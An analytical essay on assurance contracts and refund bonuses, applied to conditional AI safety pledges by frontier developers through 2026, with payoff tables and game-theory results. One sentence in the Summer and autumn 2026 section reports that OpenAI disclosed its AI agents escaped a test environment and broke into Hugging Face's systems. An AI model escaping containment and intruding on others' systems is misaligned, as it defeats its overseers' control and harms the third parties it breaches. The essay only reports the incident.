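# Assurance contracts and refund bonuses for frontier AI safety pledges

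## Why AI developers make safety promises conditional on their rivals

An assurance contract is an agreement that takes effect only if a stated number or share of parties sign it. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work the same way, charging backers only if pledges reach a target by a closing date. A refund bonus is an extra payment to everyone who signed if too few others did. Economists call an assurance contract with a refund bonus a dominant assurance contract.

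These designs are relevant to AI because the companies that build the most capable systems now say they would slow down or take more care if their competitors did the same. As of early December 2026, none of these companies appears to have signed an assurance contract. They have only made public statements, which differ considerably in how much they commit the companies to.

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A safety pledge is a developer's public promise to take a precaution that requires time or money, such as pausing a model's training until its safeguards are good enough. A conditional pledge applies only if something else happens first, in this case something rivals do. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' promises, recommends conditional pledges for measures that would be good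 if every frontier developer took them but costly and ineffective for one to take alone. It says a developer should commit to act once it is assured that all the others will too, and should explain how it could get that assurance. Developers have made such commitments much more readily than they have explained how they could get the assurance.

### Wasted effort and free riding

Careful development is a shared good, because any slowdown that lowers the chance of a catastrophe lowers it for everyone, including the companies that never slowed down. People fail to contribute to goods like this for two reasons, which the economist Amartya Sen distinguished in a 1967 article on saving for future generations. In one case, each person does best by not saving, whatever the others do. In the other, which Sen called the assurance problem, each person would gladly save if the others did, and holds back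 only because they doubt the others will. The philosopher David Schmidtz applied the distinction to public goods in general in *The Limits of Government* (1991).

Some invented numbers show the difference. Two developers can each pause or carry on. If both carry on, each scores 0. If both pause, each scores 4, because the danger falls and neither loses ground to the other. A developer that pauses alone scores −3. The remaining score is for a developer that carries on while the other pauses.

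Suppose the payoff from carrying on while the rival pauses is 2. Each developer would then rather join a rival's pause, for a payoff of 4, and only the risk of pausing alone, at −3, holds it back. This is the assurance problem. If the payoff from carrying on while the rival pauses is 6 instead, each developer does better by carrying on whatever the other does, so even certainty that the rival will pause doesn't change its choice. This is free riding, which means staying out while benefiting from others' restraint. An assurance contract removes the risk of the −3 because a lone signature never takes effect, but it doesn't directly reduce the 6.

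Journalists tend to call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, the textbook name for the version with the 6. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, for example, describes the danger that a company or country that slows alone risks defeat. That danger is the −3, which is in both versions. A contract's prospects depend heavily on a separate question, whether a developer would really exploit a rival's pause.

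Each developer may also believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it ought to keep going, as Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* A company that thinks this way will see pausing alone as bad for the world as well as for itself.

### How the promises became conditional

The best-known early call for a pause was a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. It called on all AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead attributes this to a lack of assurance, meaning that no lab could be confident the others would follow.

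Rivalry may not be the only reason the 2023 pause proposal failed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense at the time. The models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, he writes, so there was no good answer to what anyone would do with the extra time. If other executives agreed, an assurance contract would not have rescued the proposal, because assuring signatories that others will pause only helps if they see some value in a joint pause.

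The promises that companies did make in those years mostly did not depend on what their rivals promised. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a framework defining which risks it would treat as intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty, and no company's promise depended on how many others signed.

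Anthropic had already made a similar promise by itself. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

Anthropic dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others pressed on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that it made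 no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

In place of the old promise Anthropic divided its plans in two. One part covers what it expects to do whatever its rivals do. The other part consists of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to follow alone. An appendix then connects the two with commitments that depend on competitors, and the details matter, because they come closer to a conditional pledge than anything else in this history:

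- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their level of risk reduction, and will delay its own models until it can.
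- If a single competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. Here it does not promise to delay anything.

The second item is a true conditional pledge, but its condition is very demanding because the pledge does not apply if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic alone judges whether the condition holds, and it concedes that it will often not have enough information to tell.

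Anthropic can also rewrite all of this without any outsider's agreement. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a designated staff member propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance. The company revised the policy four times between February and July. One revision, in April, made it more cautious by adding that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover.

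In June 2026 Anthropic went a step further in its public statements, without promising more. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, discusses recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems design their own successors. It contains a sentence that commentators have often quoted since: "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", on the condition that the other leading developers verifiably did the same. The statement also applies only if systems exist that let developers check on each other worldwide, and at present they do not. Because "we expect that we would" is a forecast of the company's own behavior, Anthropic could fail to pause without breaking its word.

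The same essay contains some of the best evidence on free riding. Anthropic wrote that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since a developer that carries on while others pause could take the lead. Anthropic therefore presents its own hesitation as an assurance problem but expects some of its rivals to free ride. It can sincerely hold both views, and together they explain why it puts so much weight on verification, which would be much less necessary in a pure assurance problem.

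### Summer and autumn 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces in full. The signatories wrote that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

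The statement's signatories did not promise to slow down or ask any company to do so now, as Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They were individuals. The list that akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Some 267 of the signatories were anonymous, which is acceptable in a petition but would be impossible in a contract. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI worded its endorsement carefully, saying that it believes the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and hopes to contribute to work that the US government leads.

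Amodei's essay followed on September 12. It gave two reasons for urgency. AI had begun to speed up its own development since about the summer. And in July OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Amodei proposed three steps, and said that they need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
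2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally and immediately. The second and third steps are proposals, and they also have their own condition. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the essay as saying that democracies can slow down only as much as their companies' lead over those of authoritarian states, chiefly China, allows. Otherwise, the authoritarian states will pull ahead. Countries therefore face the same assurance problem as companies.

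The replies came within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), posted "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed early in the afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote in the evening that the direction was correct and the details needed working through. Only Altman made a specific promise, which was that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety (ABC News, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

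Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without any condition, and OpenAI, its main rival, followed the same day, so neither needed a contract. Outside evaluation burdens a developer but doesn't give its rivals the lead. A limit on the rate of progress might give them the lead, and no company offered to adopt one first.

Amodei published a second essay on the subject at the end of November, and this time Anthropic did slow itself down a little. According to Parekh's (2026) newsletter post *AI*, the company adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it delayed the initial training of its own next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law that would bind everyone. The gap between the two waits indicates only roughly how much more restraint the company would accept if its rivals had to accept it too, because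 a proposed law doesn't restrict the company until it passes.

### What the statements lack

None of these statements is an assurance contract, and none obliges a developer to slow down if others agree to do so. The promises in force are Anthropic's scaling policy, its waiting period and training delay, and the evaluator access that Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised. Each company made its promises independently and can withdraw them without anyone else's agreement. The table compares the main statements with five things that an assurance contract for developers would need.

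| Statement | Named group of companies | Number that must join | Deadline | Text for companies to sign | Consequence for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes, sixteen | None | Yes, for publishing a framework | Yes | None |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, February 2026 | No, "all competitors" with highly capable models | All of them | None | None | None |
| Anthropic's essay, June 2026 | No, developers "at or near the frontier" | Not stated | None | None | None |
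| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | No, individual employees | None | None | No, a request to government | None |
| Amodei's second step as outlined, September 2026 | No, frontier developers in democracies | Not stated | None | None | None |

The Seoul commitments score best, although they are the oldest and do not depend on what rivals do. They had the formal structure of a joint agreement, which the 2026 statements lack even though those statements are conditional on rivals.

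Developers' conditional statements can all be true even if no one slows down. Suppose every frontier developer adopted Anthropic's sentence from June and meant it, so that each would slow down if the others verifiably did. Everyone would have acted as expected whether all of them slowed down or none did, because in the second case nobody's condition would have been met. An assurance contract avoids this problem by making the duty to slow depend on the other developers signing, not on their slowing down. A developer can then sign first without slowing first, and the duty takes effect for all signatories at the same time.

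For that to work, the parties have to know whose signatures count and how many are enough. The phrase "other developers at or near the frontier" doesn't settle whether Meta counts, or a Chinese developer some months behind, or whether Anthropic would slow down if three of four rivals did. The parties also need a deadline, because without one every company can keep waiting to see what the others do, and no one ever learns that the attempt has failed.

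The largest gap may be that nobody has yet published a text that sets out the terms of a pause and invited the companies to sign it. In September four heads of AI companies endorsed pacing, but Berkowitz said it remained to be seen whether they agreed on what "slow" means. Amodei means that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it, and he expressly does not mean a halt to training. Musk's statement was three words long and did not explain what he meant. In its June essay, Anthropic listed the terms a credible pause would have to specify: what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates.

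Without a text, there is nothing for a company to breach and so no breach to penalize. This leaves the companies' sincerity open to doubt. On the night of the September essay, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves voluntarily, and wrote that if they did not, the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture". The dare is an unfair test of sincerity for a developer with a real assurance problem, which has good reason not to move alone. But the suspicion has some merit, because a promise to slow down if everyone else does requires nothing of a company until everyone else does. A company that expects the condition to fail can make the promise as easily as one that hopes it will hold. A contract with names, a number and a date would be a harder test, since any company that signed it might be bound by it.

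## How a threshold changes the decision to sign

Whoever drafts an assurance contract sets the text of the pledge, a closing date, the eligible group (the N parties invited to sign) and the threshold (the number K that must sign). Once K parties have signed, the contract activates and binds everyone who signed. If fewer than K have signed by the closing date, the signatories owe nothing. Parties that never signed are not bound in either case.

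Suppose five developers are offered a pledge with a threshold of four. The first three to sign take on no duty until a fourth signs, which binds all four. The fifth company can carry on as before. Each developer's decision depends on what it risks by signing and what it gains by refusing, and changing the threshold changes both.

### The dike

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) compares three arrangements using the example of a town that will flood unless its people build a dike six feet high. Each person can help or stay home. A lower dike holds nothing back, so any work on it is wasted. The table gives the payoff to one townsperson.

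| Arrangement | Helps, others don't | Helps, others do | Stays home, others don't | Stays home, others do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | −100 | 900 | 0 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people sign | 0 | 900 | 0 | 950 |
| Work starts only if everyone signs | 0 | 900 | 0 | 0 |

Without a contract, each person does better by staying home, whatever the others do. If the others stay home, digging yields −100 and staying home yields 0, and this possible loss of 100 is the assurance problem. If the others dig, digging yields 900 and staying home yields 950, so the extra 50 is the temptation to free ride.

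Now the mayor asks everyone willing to help to meet at the town hall, and promises that work will start only if enough people come to finish the dike in time. Nobody can waste effort, so the −100 becomes 0. The extra 50 remains, and Tabarrok concludes that a purely selfish townsperson still stays home, though altruism or fear of the neighbors' disapproval might persuade people to come.

Townspeople who would never knowingly free ride have only an assurance problem, which the mayor's promise solves. If AI developers' 2026 statements are sincere, a simple threshold might be all they need too.

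The mayor can announce a unanimity rule (K = N), under which work starts only if the whole town signs. Staying home then no longer earns 950, because the dike won't be built if anyone is missing. If all the others have signed, the last townsperson is pivotal: their signature decides whether the threshold is met. The rule eliminates free riding, but it also lets a single holdout prevent the dike from being built and leave the town unprotected from flooding.

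Tabarrok's table makes the lower threshold look worse than it is. Its figure of 950 applies only if the others have reached the threshold without this person. If they are exactly one short, signing earns 900 and staying home earns 0, as under unanimity. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, found that games of this kind have an equilibrium in which exactly the necessary number of people contribute, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own choice.

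With five developers and a threshold of four, there are five such equilibria, with a different company staying out in each. Every company would like to be the one that stays out, and the equilibrium doesn't determine which one does.

### Why "nobody signs" survives

Under the unanimity rule, everyone signing is an equilibrium, but so is nobody signing. A townsperson who expects all the others to refuse earns 0 whether they sign or stay home, so they have no reason to sign.

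There are many more failures of this kind. Five parties can sign or refuse in 32 combinations. All five sign in one of them. In five others, a single party refuses, and these are unstable because that party would gain 900 by signing. In the remaining 26, at least two parties refuse, so no party can bring the contract into force by changing only its own decision, and all 26 are equilibria.

Releasing people from a failed contract adds ways for it to fail. Palfrey and Rosenthal compared games with and without refunds after a failure, and found that the refund keeps every equilibrium in which people make definite choices and adds others. If three people contribute when six are needed, and they lose their money, each would rather have kept it. A refund removes that regret, so the failed attempt is stable. But when people choose at random, each equilibrium without a refund has a corresponding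 one with a refund in which more people contribute on average.

Economists disagree about how seriously to take the failures. In *Provision of Public Goods*, Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) studied a case where each person can offer any sum toward a streetlight and gets it back if the total falls short. Suppose the light costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two neighbors. If one offers nothing, the other would have to pay the whole 1 for something worth 0.6, so both offering nothing is an equilibrium.

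Bagnoli and Lipman argue that sensible people would not get stuck there. Neither neighbor should offer more than 0.6, and each knows this about the other. An offer below 0.4 therefore has no chance of getting the light built, while a slightly higher offer might succeed and costs nothing if it fails. Once Bagnoli and Lipman rule out strategies that are never better than some alternative, and require the remaining choices to withstand small mistakes by others, the light gets built in every equilibrium that remains in this example. They assume that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else. They call this a very strong assumption, but argue that a little uncertainty would not change the result much.

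The same argument works for the dike under unanimity, where a signature can't hurt and might help, but only because signing is free. It fails once Tabarrok adds a small cost, the walk to the town hall. If that cost is 10, a townsperson who signs gains 890 when everyone else signs and loses 10 when anyone refuses, so anyone who expects a refusal does better by staying home. Of the 26 failures among five parties, only the one in which nobody signs remains, because anyone who had signed a failing contract would regret the walk. That remaining failure is much more stable than it was before.

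Expectations then become self-fulfilling. If one developer expects another to refuse, it avoids the burden of the pledge by not signing. That gives the other developer good reason to refuse, as the first expected. This can happen even if neither company opposes the pledge or plans to exploit it.

How much doubt it takes to deter someone from signing depends on the size of the group and the cost of signing. With a cost of 10 and a benefit of 900, signing is worthwhile if the chance that everyone else signs is above about 1.1 percent. Suppose each of the others independently has a 90 percent chance of signing. In a group of five, the chance that the other four all sign is about 66 percent, so signing is clearly worthwhile. In a town of 51, the chance that the other 50 all sign is about 0.5 percent, so no one should sign. This fits Tabarrok's judgment that assurance contracts are not robust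 to large numbers.

It helps that there are few frontier developers, but signing might cost a company much more than a walk. At a cost of 600, even the group of five would fall just short, although each member thinks the others are very likely to sign. A refund bonus addresses this weakness by paying people who signed a contract that failed. How the organizer collects signatures can also matter.

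### Open lists

If the parties sign one after another on a list that everyone can see, the unanimity rule becomes much safer. The last party sees that all the others have signed and signs too, since that earns 900 instead of 0. The party before it can predict this and also signs, and so on back to the first. As long as each party is confident about what the others want, nobody signing is no longer a reasonable outcome.

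When the threshold is lower and people decide in turn, seeing each earlier choice, whoever refuses early has an advantage. Suppose two of three townspeople must sign. The first can decline, knowing that the other two must then both sign to reach the threshold.

In a laboratory experiment, Coats, Gronberg and Grosskopf (2009), *Simultaneous versus sequential public good provision and the role of refunds*, had people contribute to a shared good that required a minimum total. Groups did better when members contributed in sequence than when they all contributed at once. A full refund clearly improved results only for the groups that contributed at once. A likely reason is that seeing earlier contributions already gives people some of the assurance that a refund would.

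Companies invited to sign a pledge, however, would have no assigned order, so each could wait for the others. A closing date ends the waiting, but every company may hold back until the last day, in which case they are in effect deciding all at once. Without a closing date, a company that signs must also stay ready indefinitely for a duty that may never begin.

Early signers on an open list also risk revealing what they were willing to do. Cashman (2026), in *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts*, describes employees who oppose a company policy and fear retaliation. One has already signed a public letter. Four others agree with it but will sign only if enough people do. Counting themselves, one needs two names on the letter, another needs three, and the last two need five each. The letter stops at three names, because either of the remaining two would bring it only to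 four. If both signed together, it would have five names and both would be content.

Cashman's solution is for a trusted third party to hold both signatures in private and publish them together. Asking the two to sign at noon doesn't solve the problem, since one might sign while the other backs out. A certified poll that publishes only how many employees agree doesn't solve it either, because it leaves nobody publicly committed. Cashman proves that public signing can't get past such an impasse without the risk of leaving somebody exposed. Cashman also proves that if all the supporters sign, sealed signing can reach the largest group in which every member has enough protection.

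### Names that stay private until enough people sign

*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026), a related paper, studies whether people would sign a controversial statement under what Cashman calls a Social Assurance Contract. An administrator collects signatures and publishes all the names if enough people sign, and none otherwise. A sample text for a university sets the threshold at 200 faculty members and promises to destroy the letter and its signatures if fewer sign.

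In the model, a committed core, the vanguard, takes part whatever anyone else does. The others weigh the benefit of speaking publicly against the harm of appearing on the list, which shrinks as the list grows. A participant on an open list always gets both the benefit and the harm, while a signer of the sealed contract gets them only if the list reaches the threshold. Signing also carries a small burden whether or not the list reaches the threshold, such as the effort of proving one's identity and checking that the administrator is trustworthy.

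With full information this game has several equilibria, like the dike. Cashman gets a definite prediction by assuming that each person has a slightly different private impression of how favorable conditions are. Somebody who is just on the edge of joining can't tell whether the others are more or less optimistic, and so treats every turnout from nobody to everybody as equally likely. That person joins if joining pays on average across all those turnouts. The minimum benefit at which people will sign the sealed contract is then:

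*average harm across the turnouts that reach the threshold + signing cost ÷ share of turnouts that reach it*

In one of Cashman's numerical examples, the vanguard is 20 percent of the population and everyone else is available to join. The harm to each person named is 1 minus the share of the population on the list, so it falls from 0.8 to 0 as the list grows. On an open list the harm averages 0.40, and people speak only if their benefit is greater than that. A sealed contract with a threshold of 70 percent names people only if the threshold is reached, so the harm to those named averages 0.15. Signing also carries a burden of 0.06. Only 37.5 percent of the possible turnouts reach the threshold, so the benefit from a success must offset 0.06 / 0.375, or 0.16, in addition to the harm. The minimum benefit is therefore 0.15 + 0.16, or 0.31. People whose benefit lies between 0.31 and 0.40 would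 sign the sealed contract but would not speak openly.

In another example, the sealed contract's advantage is that people will sign it under less favorable conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, they speak openly when conditions are above 0.643 and sign the sealed contract when conditions are above 0.618. At 0.63, between the two thresholds, the model's formulas put about 48 percent of the population on an open list, all from the vanguard, and about 70 percent on a sealed list.

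The sealed contract has no advantage and only adds a cost if a longer list doesn't protect its members, if the vanguard is large enough to reach the threshold by itself, or if the administrator publishes the names after a failure. The threshold must also be high enough that people are willing to appear on a list of exactly that length. A higher threshold gives more protection but is harder to reach, and it makes the signing cost matter more because fewer attempts succeed.

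Signers also have to trust the administrator, who could be collecting names for the other side. Cashman gives a formula for the minimum trust at which the sealed contract still beats an open list. With the numbers from the 70 percent example, the minimum is about 96 percent, so a 5 percent suspicion of a trap would cancel the benefit. Cashman suggests using an independent custodian, such as a law firm or regulator, or an encrypted system in which several trustees must cooperate to read the list.

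People may also sign in bad faith and repudiate the statement once it appears, so the threshold needs a margin. If safety requires at least 60 names, 20 of the signers are certain to stay, and up to a fifth of the others might recant, the administrator should wait for 70 names.

This is all theory, but experiments support some of its assumptions. Cashman cites Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht (2026), who asked university students to vote on whether transgender women should compete in women's college sports. Students were less likely to give controversial answers when their names were linked to their votes, and their willingness to reveal their votes depended on how many others agreed with them.

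The model only partly fits AI developers. Investors might see a company that signs a pledge alone as the one developer willing to fall behind, and that harm would shrink as rivals signed. But secrecy is weaker in a small group. If only two companies are eligible and the contract fails, the one that signed knows the other refused. Cashman's results also require a vanguard that can reach the threshold on its own when conditions are favorable, which rules out a unanimity rule unless every company is already committed. Sealed signing also loses the benefit of taking turns, because nobody can see when only one more signature is needed.

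Publishing a pledge is also different from carrying it out. When people publish a controversial statement together, they have done what they set out to do. Cashman notes that a joint promise to strike later leaves a separate stage at which some may not follow through. The same is true of a promise to slow down AI development.

### A conditional pledge for researchers

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a partly sealed contract for individual researchers instead of companies. Each signatory would agree to stop working on AI capabilities for a minimum number of months if a minimum number of employees at every frontier lab signed the same pledge. The author left both numbers open and suggested a list of seven American and Chinese labs. Signatories could take unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work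 and do only safety research. The author took inspiration from synthetic biologists who voluntarily halted research on mirror life because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

The plan would start with a survey to find out whether researchers would accept any version of the pledge and, if not, what stops them. If enough were willing, a secure website would collect signatures under real names and verify where each signatory worked. It would keep the names confidential until every lab had reached the minimum. Meanwhile, it would publish a running count for each lab under a label such as "Org. A". The counts would show the public how many researchers would make a personal sacrifice, and would let signatories prepare when the labs were close to the minimum.

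The trigger must be met at every lab, so the outcome depends on the lab with the least willing staff. The July 2026 employee statement gives a rough idea of how difficult this is. Only 18 of its entries came from outside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and pledging to stop work is a far greater commitment than signing a statement.

The public counts are a compromise between open and sealed signing. People can see progress without seeing names, but every employer also learns that a campaign is under way. If the count at one lab stayed near zero, researchers at the other six would conclude that signing is pointless and not sign, helping to cause the failure they expected.

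The proposal has no closing date. Its author suggests that people should be able to revoke a pledge if their circumstances change, and should do so if they leave the lab where they signed. The author treats revocation as a minor logistical matter, but it could affect the whole design. If signatories can withdraw at any time, some may do so as the trigger approaches, when they might soon have to honor the pledge. The counts would then overstate how many people are prepared to stop.

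The author acknowledges other obstacles. The website would have to confirm that people work at a lab without alerting the lab, and the author knows of no risk-free way to authenticate a work email address. Researchers who stop work could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face government scrutiny. Others may think their own work is harmless, or doubt that a stoppage would achieve anything. Publishing the names when the threshold is reached would also give employers a list of participants before anyone has stopped work.

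A commenter raised a more basic objection, that progress may depend more on computing resources and data than on researchers, so a walkout would barely slow it. The same commenter wanted the pledge to require safety work explicitly, and estimated that less trustworthy labs were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need xAI staff to take part. The author replied that xAI and Meta were already on the list and that most people think the labs still need their researchers, but conceded that researchers may not have much time left in which they could have a major impact. That concession became more important four months later, when Amodei said that AI had begun to speed up its own development, because a lab loses less from a walkout if AI systems do more of its research.

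## How a refund bonus makes signing worthwhile

A refund bonus gives parties who expect too few others to sign a reason to sign themselves, because signers receive the bonus if the contract fails. Tabarrok proposed the idea in 1998 under the name "dominant assurance contract".

*Making Markets Work Better*, a Cato Unbound essay by the same economist, gives a simple example. Ten people would each get $100 of value from a public good that costs $800 to produce. An entrepreneur promises to produce it if all ten sign up and pay $80 each. If fewer than ten sign, the entrepreneur refunds those who did and pays them a $5 bonus each. A person who signs therefore makes $5 if anyone else refuses. If the other nine all sign, the tenth gains $20 by signing, since the good is worth $100 to them, and gets nothing by refusing. Signing is the better choice whatever the others do. The most the entrepreneur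 can owe is $45 in bonuses, if nine people sign.

### The contract and the proof

In the general version, an entrepreneur first decides whether to offer N people a contract with terms F, S and K, and each person then accepts or rejects it. If fewer than K accept, the entrepreneur pays F to each person who accepted. If K or more accept, each of them pays the entrepreneur S, and the entrepreneur produces a good worth V to all N people, including those who rejected the contract.

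| | Contract fails | Contract succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Person signs | F | V − S |
| Person refuses | 0 | V |

In a safety pledge, S would represent the burden of keeping the pledge, and V the benefit of having it in force. Nobody would collect S. Developers' real payoffs are more complicated, since a company that stays out may also gain ground on its rivals.

Now suppose that the contract needs everyone (K = N), that the good is worth more than its price (V > S), and that the bonus is above zero. Any one person faces only two possibilities:

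- All the others sign. Signing then yields V − S, which is positive, and refusing sinks the contract and yields 0.
- At least one other person refuses. The contract fails whatever this person does, so signing yields F and refusing yields 0.

Signing is better whether or not all the others sign, so no party has to guess what they will do. Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy, which gives the dominant assurance contract its name. The only equilibrium is the one in which everyone signs. Under a unanimity rule without the bonus, five parties could also get stuck in any of 26 equilibria in which the contract fails, and the bonus eliminates all of them.

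If signing itself has a cost, the bonus must exceed it. In the dike example, the walk to the town hall cost 10, so a bonus of 11 would be enough. A signer would then be 1 better off if the contract failed and 890 better off if it succeeded. Above that minimum, Tabarrok notes, the bonus can be as small as the entrepreneur likes.

To maximize profit, an entrepreneur will set the price just below V and require everyone to sign. In the ten-person example, that would bring in almost $1,000 and leave a profit of almost $200. Competition between entrepreneurs would push the price down toward $80, each person's share of the cost.

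### Lower thresholds

When fewer than all N people need to sign, signing is no longer dominant. In a version of the example with the same price and bonus, eight signatures out of ten are enough. If eight others have signed, a ninth signer pays $80 for a good that will be provided anyway, so signing yields $20 while refusing yields $100.

The contract nevertheless succeeds in every equilibrium in which people make definite choices. The proof goes through the possible numbers of signers:

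- With six or fewer, anyone who refused could sign and collect $5, because the contract would still fail.
- With seven, anyone who refused could bring the contract into force by signing, and get $20 instead of nothing.
- With eight, nobody wants to change. A signer who withdrew would sink the contract and lose the $20, and the two who refused already have $100.
- With nine or ten, any signer could withdraw, save $80 and still enjoy the good.

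Exactly eight people therefore sign. In general, K people sign, and they could be any K of the N, so this example has 45 possible groups of signers. In a talk on Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* page, Tabarrok describes people signing up for the bonus until someone pushes the total over the threshold.

The result reverses if the good is worth less than its price, for example if it is worth $70 and costs each signer $80. With seven signers, nobody wants to become the eighth and lose $10, and the seven have no reason to withdraw because each collects a $5 bonus. Every equilibrium then has exactly K − 1 signers, and the entrepreneur pays $35 and produces nothing. This never happens in Tabarrok's model, because the entrepreneur knows V and would not offer such a contract. A real funder who misjudged what the parties wanted could attract people who sign only because they expect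 the contract to fail and pay them the bonus.

The payoff table also shows that the bonus does little to prevent free riding. If the contract succeeds without a person's signature, refusing yields V and signing yields V − S, however large F is. Free riding disappears only when each signature is pivotal, as under the unanimity rule. A commenter on moyamo's (2023) *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem* would not want to rely on that rule to stop an asteroid, because somebody will always refuse for an obscure reason.

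With a lower threshold, people may not be able to tell who will stay out, and each may in effect choose at random. Tabarrok mentions this kind of equilibrium and sets it aside, but it can be much worse than the others. Suppose four of five people must sign, again with a value of $100, a price of $80 and a bonus of $5. In the random equilibrium, each person signs with about 59 percent probability, and the contract succeeds only about 31 percent of the time.

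But if the entrepreneur can exclude people who didn't sign, for example with a tollgate on a bridge, refusing yields nothing whatever the others do, so signing is dominant at every threshold. A dike, however, protects people whether or not they signed, and so does a slowdown that lowers the risk of a catastrophe.

### A guarantee that nobody has to use

When the unanimity version works as intended, everyone signs and the entrepreneur never pays the bonus, but offering it can still change what people do. Tabarrok compares the bonus to deposit insurance, which Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig analyzed in a 1983 paper on bank runs.

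A bank can fail just because people expect that it might. The Mercatus Center's *Deposit Insurance Is Not Free* explains that depositors who would prefer to leave their money in a bank, even a solvent one, rush to withdraw it if they fear losing it. If the government guarantees their money, they have no reason to rush, so the run doesn't happen and the guarantee costs nothing.

A refund bonus works only if people believe it will be paid. Diamond and Dybvig assigned the guarantee on bank deposits to the government because it can raise money through taxes at any time. Tabarrok assumes the contract is enforceable, and adds that the entrepreneur would pay the bonus for the same reason lotteries pay prizes after selling the tickets.

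In practice, deposit insurance costs money because governments frequently have to cover the losses of failed banks, according to the Mercatus Center's *The Explicit Costs of Government Deposit Insurance*. A guarantee can stop a panic at a sound bank, but it can't fix an unsound one. Similarly, a refund bonus can help when companies want a pledge but wrongly expect it to fail, though it can't make them want a pledge that would leave them worse off.

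### Bonuses in proportion to contributions

Tabarrok's contract offers everyone the same price. Zubrickas (2014), in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, let people choose how much to offer. If the offers fall short of a target, each person gets their money back, plus a share of a fixed bonus pool in proportion to what they offered:

*bonus = (own offer ÷ total offers) × pool*

Suppose the pool in the ten-person example is $50, nine people offer $80 each, and the tenth offers nothing. The offers total $720, and each of the nine receives a bonus of about $5.56.

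In equilibrium, contributions add up to exactly the target, as *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding* (Damle, Moti and colleagues, 2018) explains. If the total is below the target, someone can claim a larger share of the bonus pool by offering a little more. If it is above, any contributor can save money by offering a little less.

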